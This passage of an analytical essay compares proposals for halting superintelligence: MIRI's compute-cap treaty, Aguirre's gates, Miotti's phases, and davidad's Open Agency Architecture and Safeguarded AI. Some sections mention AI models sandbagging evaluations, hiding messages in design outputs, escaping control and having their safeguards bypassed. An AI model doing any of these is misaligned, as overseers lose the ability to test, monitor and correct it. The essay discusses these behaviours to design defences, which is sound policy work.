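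The entrant thinks the treaty could be repaired by requiring competence and checkable results instead of independent regulators. International staff could train and equip local inspectors, and observe their work while doing so. Party committees already sit inside Chinese technology firms and could enforce the rules there, though the entrant admits that more central control brings its own risks. Most importantly, the rewards should come before Phase 1. They could include advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in GUARD and exclusive use of the best tested models. The entrant also warns against concluding that China can't take part. The United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle, and China's central control could make enforcement easier if its leaders wanted to enforce the rules.

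Most of this evidence comes from air pollution, finance and shopping apps, so it shows how enforcement has failed in China but not that it would fail for AI. It does weaken Miotti's assurance that when major governments decide to do something, it gets done. The fourth problem is the hardest, because it has little to do with China's political system. Also, once a country has learned to make its own chips, access to foreign ones is a poor reward for staying in the treaty, and that is when the treaty would most need to keep it in.

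### The science behind Phase 2

Miotti and colleagues want Phase 2 to produce a science of intelligence and a reliable way to measure it (a metrology). Regulators could then find the level of ability at which AI becomes superintelligence and keep AI well below it.

Miotti would begin with what he calls grounded benchmarks, which give AIs the same tasks as people who work remotely and compare the results. Many AI tests resemble exams, and a developer can train a model to pass them. A minister can learn from the scores that one model is two points ahead of another, but not whether either could replace a salesperson. Under the Phase 0 licences, regulators would also treat an AI that outperformed remote workers as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation its training took. This would help regulators cover capable AIs that more efficient algorithms let developers train below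 the threshold, provided the regulators know those AIs exist.

Docker doubted that the theory would come first. He thought inventors usually tinker, sell something unsafe and improve it, as may have happened with the steam engine. Miotti agreed that companies can build AI without a theory, as they are doing now. But he objected that tinkerers learn from their failures, and people might not survive a failure with superintelligence. The designers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they could at least calculate the risk because they understood nuclear physics.

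This is a good argument for wanting a theory, but it gives no reason to expect one within 20 years. Miotti's comparison with temperature isn't reassuring either, since roughly two and a half centuries passed between the first crude instruments for showing heat and Lord Kelvin's absolute scale in 1848. AI researchers have much better tools and already have plenty of models to study, but they would be developing a theory of general intelligence under rules that forbid them to build the most informative examples.

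The other part of Phase 2 is AI that is safe by design. Developers would specify what a system may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it meets the specification, given a model of its surroundings. This is called formal verification, and Miotti notes that engineers already use such methods for some military helicopter and nuclear software. He would start by proving properties of an AI's core parts under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. Narrow AI could help with the proofs. In 2024 he pointed to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and to davidad's work at ARIA on a language for specifications.

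The helicopter example covers the easier part of the problem, because people wrote that software and can say what each part is for. Nobody wrote the weights of a large AI model. A proof also covers only what is in the specification and the model of the surroundings. If the engineers forgot that an operator might copy an answer into an email, the answer could get out even though the proof held.

### Does "transformative AI" include superintelligence?

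In the interview, Miotti described the goal of Phase 2 as transformative AI, "not super intelligence". He meant tools that could automate as much mental and physical work as people wanted. Society would decide which work to keep for humans, and he would personally keep political leadership human.

Miotti expects such AI to look more like AlphaFold than like an agent that can do anything. The plan depends on this restriction because he also thinks danger begins once an AI is as generally capable as a person and can do AI research. Breadth would therefore have to come from many separate tools, each limited to its own field. But a company could connect a tool that plans, one that writes software and one that runs experiments, and the combination might amount to a general system. Miotti did not explain how a regulator would distinguish such a system from a set of separate tools.

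None of the three phases includes building superintelligence, but Miotti left open the possibility of building it later. He said humanity shouldn't develop it "until we know how to control it", and he agreed when Docker suggested that the ban should last as long as it takes to understand and align such systems. He doubts that anyone could predict the limits of a "God-like AI", but he thinks even such an AI couldn't fulfil some people's hopes, since only one person can be the best at something and some people want others to suffer. The plan ends with controlled AI below superintelligence, and nobody is assigned to decide whether to go further.

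### How each phase ends

The 20 years are a minimum, based partly on how long Miotti expects the work to take. He thinks governments and scientists could finish sooner if they moved very fast, but he allows extra time because large projects overrun. Nothing in the interview or the summary indicates that the prohibition expires in year 20.

To get from Safety to Stability, the governments of the major AI countries must pass working national laws and then sign a treaty. Miotti did not say how many countries must sign or which ones the treaty could do without. If they fail to agree, only the countries that have already acted will be restrained, and he expects competition to erode their limits. Failure could therefore undo Phase 0 as well. This supports the entrant's case for offering rewards from the start, even though doing so would mean running the first two phases together.

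According to the summary, Phase 2 begins once the world has prevented rogue superintelligence and has a stable international system. Neither the summary nor the interview gives a test for stability, such as a number of years without a serious violation, or names anyone to judge it. If the system proved unstable, it would make sense to stay in Phase 1 and repair it. But the measurement work can't wait until the system is stable, because the Phase 0 limit on general intelligence already depends on it, and Miotti wants governments to start on it now. The move to Phase 2 would therefore be more a change of priorities than a formal decision.

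Phase 2 has no defined end point. Miotti hopes people will decide through democratic deliberation what to automate and how to share the wealth, and he doesn't claim to have the answers. If the science takes longer than expected, the prohibition can stay in force, but regulators would have to keep lowering the compute caps as algorithms improve.

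## How much AI can a pause leave running?

Planners who rely on a compute cap also have to choose its initial level. Two of the stricter proposals use the cap for different purposes and start a thousandfold apart. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre would begin with a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

### The MIRI draft: old models stay, large new ones stop

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that MIRI wrote it partly because members of Congress and others had asked what legislation would help. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, and the dangerous scale of training is unknown, a cap on training that is too high could kill everyone, while one that is too low would only forgo some benefits, so MIRI chose a low cap.

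The draft divides new training runs into three bands:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers submit their code and data in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the site, must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the coalition's technical body grants an exception.

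Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also set one threshold for prohibition and another for regulation. Scher and colleagues add a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can stop anyone from modifying them heavily.

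People could therefore keep using existing versions of ChatGPT. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could allow runs above 10^24 for self-driving cars or medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto an exception.

To enforce this, governments would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out a run in the monitored band unnoticed, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

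Inspectors would watch how declared chips were used, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. A member country would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of a formal demand. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a country that was building superintelligence, even if that country had never signed the agreement.

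### Aguirre's two gates

Aguirre wants to close one "gate" to superintelligence and another to AGI, and he uses different methods for each.

The proposal would block superintelligence by capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system may run at 10^20 FLOP/s. The speed cap is included because a legally trained model could still become dangerous if its owner gave it enough hardware to think much faster than people can follow. By the proposal's conversion, this cap is roughly 100,000 H100s working for a single system. A cluster of that size would need almost four months to perform 10^27 operations.

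Aguirre also counts computation more broadly than companies usually do. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a smaller, cheaper one with another 2 × 10^26. Aguirre adds the large model's training computation to the smaller model's, for a total of 1.1 × 10^27. The smaller model would be illegal, even though neither run exceeded the cap by itself.

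Aguirre doubts that such caps can prevent AGI. He thinks that unless a cap is quite low, it will probably allow systems powerful enough to disrupt society. He therefore relies on liability and licensing for the second gate. Companies that build or operate a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be liable for the harm it did, even if nobody could prove that they were at fault. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. He hopes companies will decide that AGI isn't worth the risk.

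The licences also depend on the three properties. A developer could freely train a system with only one of them. For a system with two, the developer would have to register the training and pass a safety review and independent audits before release. A system with all three would need approval before training, and its safety case would have to guarantee, among other things, an off-switch that nobody can remove.

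In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre proposes Tool AI, which includes question-answering "oracles", superhuman specialists and general systems at about human level. He would give biologists and physicists better tools rather than replace them, and he accepts that some cures would come later as a result. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of growth. But even Tool AI could put many people out of work or help criminals make chemical weapons, and Aguirre is unsure whether society can manage it.

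Much of the enforcement would be built into chips. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), Aguirre describes chips that connect only to approved chips and stop after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renews their permission. Regulators could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, since no signal travels faster than light. They wouldn't need to see users' data. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version.

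Scher and colleagues are less optimistic because they think owners could probably exploit security flaws in today's chips to get around remote monitoring. They expect robust controls to take two to five years to develop, so they want inspectors on site first. This agrees with the low grade that monitoring through chips received from Barnett and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers. Aguirre's enforcement would be less intrusive than MIRI's, but it is further from being ready.

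### Which models would be illegal to train?

The table compares the two training caps with real models. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are widely used third-party estimates. The AlphaFold figure follows from Aguirre's statement that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | about 2 × 10^20 | Legal, no approval needed | Legal |
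| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Illegal, 3 times the cap | Legal |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | Illegal, 5 times the cap | Legal |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | Illegal, 20 times the cap | Legal, with reporting |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Illegal, 500 times the cap | Legal, with reporting, at half the cap |

Aguirre would require reports on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which ControlAI would require a training licence. Grok 4 is only a factor of two below his cap on training compute. He would also count the compute used to generate training data, which could close that gap if other AIs produced much of Grok 4's data.

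Aguirre's caps alone would hardly affect the industry, but his licences would affect it much more. In his examples, GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert, while OpenAI's later model o3 reaches expert level. An agent with that expertise that also worked through long projects unsupervised would be general, autonomous and expert, and companies now sell agents that come close. Aguirre's plan might therefore make it difficult to release a product that MIRI would let people keep using, although MIRI would stop most of that product's successors.

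Under the MIRI draft, the company that wanted to train a hospital assistant with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need a medical exception, because its run would be 30 times the cap. Without the exception, it could use up to 10^23 FLOP to adapt an existing model. Under Aguirre's plan, it could register the run and start. It could probably also avoid the strictest liability if the assistant only answered doctors' questions.

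### How a fixed cap erodes

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would be as good after one year as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is today. After five years, it would match a run 243 (3^5) times as large, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 12 times the total used to train GPT-4 and about half the total for Grok 4.

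If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the five-year factor would be 6^5, or 7,776. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then match what took 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. That is nearly 16 times Grok 4's total and almost eight times Aguirre's cap.

The thousandfold gap between the two caps therefore amounts to only a few years of progress. A developer under MIRI's cap could match what Aguirre's cap allows today after about six years at the slower rate, or about four at the faster rate.

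This arithmetic assumes that progress would continue at the same pace during a halt. It might slow down, because researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest models. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could leave regulators with very little warning.

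One remedy is to lower the cap. To offset a threefold annual gain, MIRI's cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which is below the level at which training would initially require permission. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years, and eventually regulators would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

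Aguirre's cap starts higher, so it would reach that point later. But he notes that the computation needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a compute limit wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable AI followed that trend.

Testing would show regulators how far a cap had eroded. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models from the monitored band to find out what abilities developers can now get from a legal amount of computation. It could pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and its director could tighten a threshold immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Testing also requires access to companies' secrets, and it can only find a dangerous ability once a model has it. A model that deliberately underperforms might still pass, as the ControlAI sprint entry warned.

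### Should governments ban the research?

Scher and colleagues want to slow the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Their draft covers better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training them on scattered computers, and improvements to AI chips. Officials would class each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. A university team that found a way to train language models with a tenth of the computation might have to report the discovery to a government agency and keep it secret.

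This is a serious restriction on open science. To verify compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to monitor a significant fraction of the top researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

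Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that they may have to be somewhat broad within it. They respond to critics who fear authoritarianism that the current course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

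They also cite two precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Neither precedent settles the matter. The Asilomar rules were voluntary, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear rule violates free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

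I find the argument about algorithms hard to answer if the halt is to last for decades.

The ban's effect on alignment research is a harder question. Work that explains why a model behaves as it does may also show developers how to train a stronger one, but the ban can end well only if that work succeeds. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI work from dangerous work.

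Aguirre would forbid only intrinsically dangerous projects, such as AI that replicates itself or improves itself without human involvement, and proposes no general ban on better algorithms. His plan would restrict scientific research less, but regulators would have to lower the cap sooner.

### Is compute a good enough proxy for danger?

Computation can be a poor guide to a model's ability. AlphaFold needed only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computation, and a virology model of AlphaFold's size might be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Aguirre accepts this, calling compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive.

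Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Developers can calculate in advance how much compute a training run will use, which is a good reason to use compute as a first filter, provided that somebody also tests the models that pass through it.

The proxy works less well for models that already exist. Better prompts and longer computation, which o1 relies on, can both improve an old model without any training. Aguirre's speed limit covers part of this problem. Scher and colleagues rely more on the weakness of the old models. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. If they could, inspectors would have to monitor what every large data centre was using its models for, which is much harder than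 checking for new training runs.

That judgement is more than a year old, and companies' growing use of AI to develop AI makes it doubtful. It may therefore no longer be possible to leave all existing models running on the terms the MIRI draft proposed. Scher and colleagues had warned that monitoring would become more expensive, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

### Can tools add up to an agent?

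Miotti left open how a regulator would distinguish a set of separate tools from a general system. Aguirre answers more fully in *Engineering the future*, where he accepts that a combination of tools may be both highly general and highly capable. He would allow such a system if no single component came close to AGI, people could understand the communication between components, and people still made the important decisions. If the system acted by itself, its developer would have to estimate how likely it was to exceed its limits and justify that estimate.

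Suppose a drug company connects a model that proposes molecules, another that predicts their side effects and a third that writes instructions for a laboratory robot. If a chemist reads each proposal and decides which molecules to make, the combination could count as Tool AI. Removing the chemist to save time would turn the same three models into a much more autonomous system.

Aguirre's rules partly anticipate this. He treats a system as autonomous if someone "can easily" make it carry out long tasks without supervision, so a developer couldn't escape the rules by selling a passive model that customers could quickly turn into an agent. He also counts the total computation behind every model that contributes to an answer, so three models of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each would exceed the cap if used together, even though each would be legal alone.

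These rules are useful, but they depend on regulators knowing how customers combine their tools. Aguirre also admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because improving one tends to improve the others. He suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid questions about how to act. Both limits would make the tools less useful, and a company with less careful rivals would be tempted to leave them out.

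### How would each halt end?

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last much longer in case alignment proves very difficult.

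The details remain open, including how many years of success would be enough. Any change to the treaty requires consensus on an Executive Council that begins with only two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore prolong the halt on its own, and together they could end it over everyone else's objections.

The halt could also end badly. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

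Under Aguirre's plan, a company could build AGI below the compute caps as soon as it convinced its national regulator that the system was safe. The caps themselves could rise only if an international agency judged the change safe, and Aguirre suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. Researchers can currently produce such proofs only for quite short programs and simple properties, so the caps could stay in place for a very long time. He also wants a "meaningful global inclusive discussion" before anyone raises them, but his implementation plan has no voting rule for turning that discussion into a decision.

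## What would the Open Agency Architecture have bounded AI build?

Under davidad's Open Agency Architecture, people and AI would build a mathematical model of the world and use it to check a powerful system's plans before the system acted. That system would then help end the acute risk period ethically, without creating a catastrophic risk worse than the existing one. davidad wanted to use proof while the danger was still present, earlier than Aguirre or Miotti would. Aguirre would raise his compute caps only for AI with provable safety guarantees, and Miotti puts proof in the last phase of A Narrow Path.

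*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explained the design, and davidad proofread it. He doubted that human feedback would be enough to align large language models, or that researchers could take an arbitrary trained model apart and understand it. Building an understandable model of the world piece by piece seemed easier to him.

### Drexler's broader model

The name and many of the high-level ideas come from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single AI agent that makes its plans in private and then carries them out.

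Suppose a company wants to build a factory. In an open agency, several AI models propose plans on request, and other models criticise them and help people choose one. The company discards most of the proposals. Separate agents then do the work in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results. Drexler thinks this arrangement would make imperfect alignment less dangerous, because no single system controls the whole process. He also warns that dividing the roles doesn't limit the models' abilities. An extremely capable model could fill any or all of the roles.

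Drexler's model has no proof step, so a bad plan gets through if all the critics miss the same flaw. One reader also objected that an agency of mostly aligned agents could still go wrong as a whole, for instance if every part has a reason to seek a larger budget. davidad's Open Agency Architecture keeps the separate roles but adds a formal description of the world, formal limits on what may happen and a checker that rejects any plan without a proof. It is designed for one enormous job, whereas Drexler's model is a general way of organising AI work.

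### From a model of the world to a proof

Language models of nearly human-level ability would first build a model of the world by translating scientific knowledge into a formal language, and human experts would check the result line by line. Kolly and Segerie compare this world model to a combination of Google Earth and the video games Grand Theft Auto and Kerbal Space Program. It would change scale as needed. To predict what a robot does in a room, for example, it would include the laws of chemistry only if somebody was running a chemistry experiment there. Where scientists disagree, it would contain several competing theories. davidad accepted that building it would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

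Meanwhile, the people with a stake in the outcome would negotiate the conditions the system must meet. AI models would help them express these conditions in the formal language, then search for situations in which every condition was met but people were still unhappy. Most of the conditions would be prohibitions, such as a ban on increasing anyone's probability of dying, and a few would describe what the system should achieve.

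Developers would then train an AI inside the world model by reinforcement learning, which improves a system through trial and error. This would produce a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the system has observed so far. Developers would train several policies, and a program would compare how well each served each stakeholder. Only a policy with a proof that it respected the limits could go ahead. Even then, people would study it with ordinary methods, such as paying experts to try to make it misbehave.

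The exact definitions came later, from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Bengio and Russell:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. Given a situation and an action, it returns the probabilities of what could happen next. If nobody knows the right probabilities, it returns a set of possibilities.
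- A specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It gives every combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm.
- A verifier is a program that calculates or bounds that number. The policy passes only if the number falls within the permitted range.
- A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that somebody else can check. Finding a proof may take an extraordinarily capable AI, but a few hundred lines of code written by people can check one.

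For a limit on harm, the guarantee could take this form:

P(harm before time T | π, m) ≤ δ, for every m in M

Here π is the policy, M is the set of world models the experts have accepted, T is how long the guarantee lasts, and δ is the highest probability of harm the stakeholders will tolerate. The guarantee must hold for every m. If the experts can't decide between two theories, the policy has to be safe under both, and nobody has to estimate which is more likely.

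To handle such sets, davidad chose infra-Bayesianism, a branch of mathematics for calculating the worst case across many possible models. According to Kolly and Segerie, Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop it, claims that only three people in the world fully understand the main writings on it. That is a difficulty for a project that needs experts from every science to check its work.

### A power-grid controller

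A power grid can illustrate how such a proof could work. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann uses one as an example of a system too complicated to verify by traditional methods. The version here is much simpler, and its numbers are invented.

The grid should run at 50 hertz. Let x be the difference between its actual frequency and 50, and suppose the specification counts any difference larger than 0.5 as harm. Every second, a small neural network uses x to set how much power a large battery supplies or absorbs. In the world model, the battery changes the frequency by exactly the amount u that the network sets, and everything else, such as people switching on their kettles, changes it by an amount d of at most 0.1 in either direction. The next difference is therefore x + u + d.

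An AI searches for a proof and offers a certificate that, whenever the difference is 0.2 or less, the network's order brings it to 0.1 or less. The kettles can then add at most 0.1, so the difference one second later is again 0.2 or less. The same reasoning applies to every later second. If the grid starts within 0.2 of its target, it stays there, and the difference never comes near 0.5.

The verifier still has to confirm that the network behaves as the certificate claims. There are infinitely many numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, so instead of testing each one, the verifier divides the range into short intervals and calculates the highest and lowest orders the network could give within each. If these limits are too loose to confirm the claim, it divides the interval again. This method, called branch and bound, covers every number in the range.

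The proof shows that the controller is safe within the model. Engineers still have to assume that the kettles never add more than 0.1, the battery responds instantly, the sensor is accurate and nobody has tampered with the computer. They also assume that frequency is the right thing to measure. If a tree brings down a power line, a hospital can lose electricity while the grid stays at 50 hertz.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the engineers believe that their assumptions fail in at most one second out of a billion. A week has 604,800 seconds, so if they are right, the policy will be safe for a week with a probability of at least 99.94%. That would satisfy stakeholders who accept a risk of one in 1,000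 per week. But if the assumptions really fail in one second out of a million, the proof is still valid and the guaranteed probability is only about 55%.

The value of ε comes from data and judgement rather than proof, as it would if the engineers had only run tests. The proof removes doubt about how the network behaves in untested situations, but not doubt about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore keep checking the model while the system runs. If a monitor recorded a disturbance of 0.15, it would hand control to a simpler backup that engineers had verified under weaker assumptions. The backup might disconnect some factories. Just switching the controller off wouldn't be safe, because the grid would then have no controller.

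### What would the finished system do?

The Open Agency Architecture was meant for far more ambitious work than running a grid. Its main policy would write instructions for many narrower AIs and train each one for a small task, such as writing a program or operating a robot. All of them would have deadlines, and Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the main policy and a minute for the narrow agents. An agent that kept working past its deadline would lose reward, so training would teach it to stop. davidad regarded this as a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button. If the results were disappointing, people could delete the main policy and start over.

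Stakeholders would choose how the system ended the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie mention two possibilities, "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". davidad's post refers to an initial period in which the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure. The system would have limits on its time, role and methods, but it would have to change the world enough that nobody could build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

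In 2022, davidad estimated that the programme would take five to ten years. Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, thought 30 to 60 years was more realistic. Kolly and Segerie wanted researchers to begin with the mathematics, since nobody had run a simulation based on infra-Bayesianism and no formal language was broad enough to cover all the sciences. The world model and the negotiations would follow, then the search for a policy, and finally deployment.

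The proposal has a purpose, but in setting out the steps, neither davidad nor Kolly and Segerie said how to tell that the acute risk period was over or who would decide. davidad hoped that simple prohibitions would keep the system safe for a few weeks while people found something better. Afterwards, they would work on the philosophy needed for an AI that humanity could trust with much more. If the better solution took decades, the world would depend all that time on limits designed for weeks, a danger that Kolly and Segerie acknowledge.

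### From the architecture to Safeguarded AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* keeps the model, the specification and the verifier, but applies them to AI in general. Its examples include translating software between programming languages, driving cars and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence in dangerous systems. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers with better theories later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

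The paper also ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a proof short enough for a person to read at the top. It counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, but recommends that developers use weaker methods until stronger ones are ready. It also argues that partial successes would be valuable. For example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens would be useful even if nobody modelled the whole world.

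ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output before anyone uses it. The second aim preserved some of the Open Agency Architecture's ambition, because a gatekeeper protects the world only if everyone with dangerous AI uses one.

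The programme has changed a great deal since then:

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | Languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA expanded this part and gave it the money from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
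| Applications | Safeguarded products for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA dropped the second round of funding and turned to cybersecurity |

davidad explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and he would probably have rejected every applicant for the £18 million. ARIA agreed to stop the selection shortly before applications closed.

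The programme changed its applications because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Showing that AI could be used more safely would therefore have less effect than ARIA had hoped. Ammann, who took over from davidad as director in 2026, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to attack.

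So far, most of the money has gone into theory. davidad expected researchers to publish a document of several hundred pages in September 2026, setting out the mathematics for combining models of different kinds and scales. Programmers have started building a database in which many AIs can work on the same proof, and he expects useful modelling tools by the end of 2027. One funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

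Cybersecurity comes next. In 2025, davidad's favoured test was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic controllers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a new funding round that opened in September 2026. Teams working in eight-week sprints will use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack the results. This is a sensible test of whether verified software can withstand attack, but it can't show whether anyone could verify a plan to end the acute risk period, which the programme no longer tries to establish.

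### What does davidad believe now?

davidad still thinks the technical approach could work, but he has given up on the politics. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he explained that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed international coordination. Researchers would develop a safe way to use AI, and every country and company with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt it or something equivalent.

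He no longer considers this feasible. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that China had a large project to make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. In davidad's view, Chinese leaders have enough reason to expect success that a general slowdown isn't in their interest, even if the project eventually fails. He also thinks some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down. A major accident could change their minds, though he considers this unlikely. He sees more hope for an agreement against misuse, in which both countries restrict their strongest models to vetted organisations.

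The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked davidad what the world could do with a pause if it had to have one. His answer is probably the clearest description of what bounded AI might do in an interim phase. People would keep a superintelligence in a secure container, which he thinks could hold for at least 20 or 30 years, and give it only problems that have a single correct answer.

Suppose people want a design for a protective mask. If thousands of designs meet the requirements for cost, weight and filtering, the AI can choose among them, and it could use that choice to hide a message in the pattern of the surface. To prevent this, the engineers add perhaps 50 tiebreakers. Among equally good masks, the AI must choose the smoothest, then the one with the most even curvature, and so on until only one design remains. The AI has to prove that its answer is that design. It can still refuse to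 answer, but it can't hide anything else in its output.

davidad estimates that between 5 and 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this precisely. That would be a very large contribution from a machine that nobody trusts, and it would leave about nine-tenths of the economy without superintelligence. A government that wanted the rest would be under constant pressure to loosen the rules.

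He has also changed his mind about alignment. He expects some dangerous AIs to escape human control, but he also expects many well-aligned ones. These could cooperate against the dangerous ones if they could reliably prove things to one another, which Safeguarded AI's tools would let them do. He now puts the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. His evidence is mainly his own long conversations with successive models, which seemed to him to become wiser from 2025 onwards. In the interview he also cited experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure software and it began praising Hitler. He takes this as a sign that good and bad behaviour each carry over between subjects, so training a model to be good in some ways may improve it in others.

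This is more a personal judgement than a finding. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), davidad says that making an AI behave well is "much much easier" than he had thought. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered what goodness is, and that people's morals fail badly outside familiar situations. In part, davidad has returned to an old belief. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls dismissing AI risk 14 years earlier because he thought minds would naturally be drawn towards good values.

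A reader can accept davidad's political argument without sharing his optimism about alignment. That reader would see a technically plausible plan without the coordination to support it, and would have much less reason than davidad to expect friendly AIs to make up for that lack.

### Is the model right where it matters?

Labenz told davidad that world models seemed to move his uncertainty from the AI to the models themselves.

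Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a good model includes its own uncertainty, so more uncertainty means a weaker guarantee. They also argue that any AI able to take over the world would need to predict it reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, they argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, but a formal model makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them.

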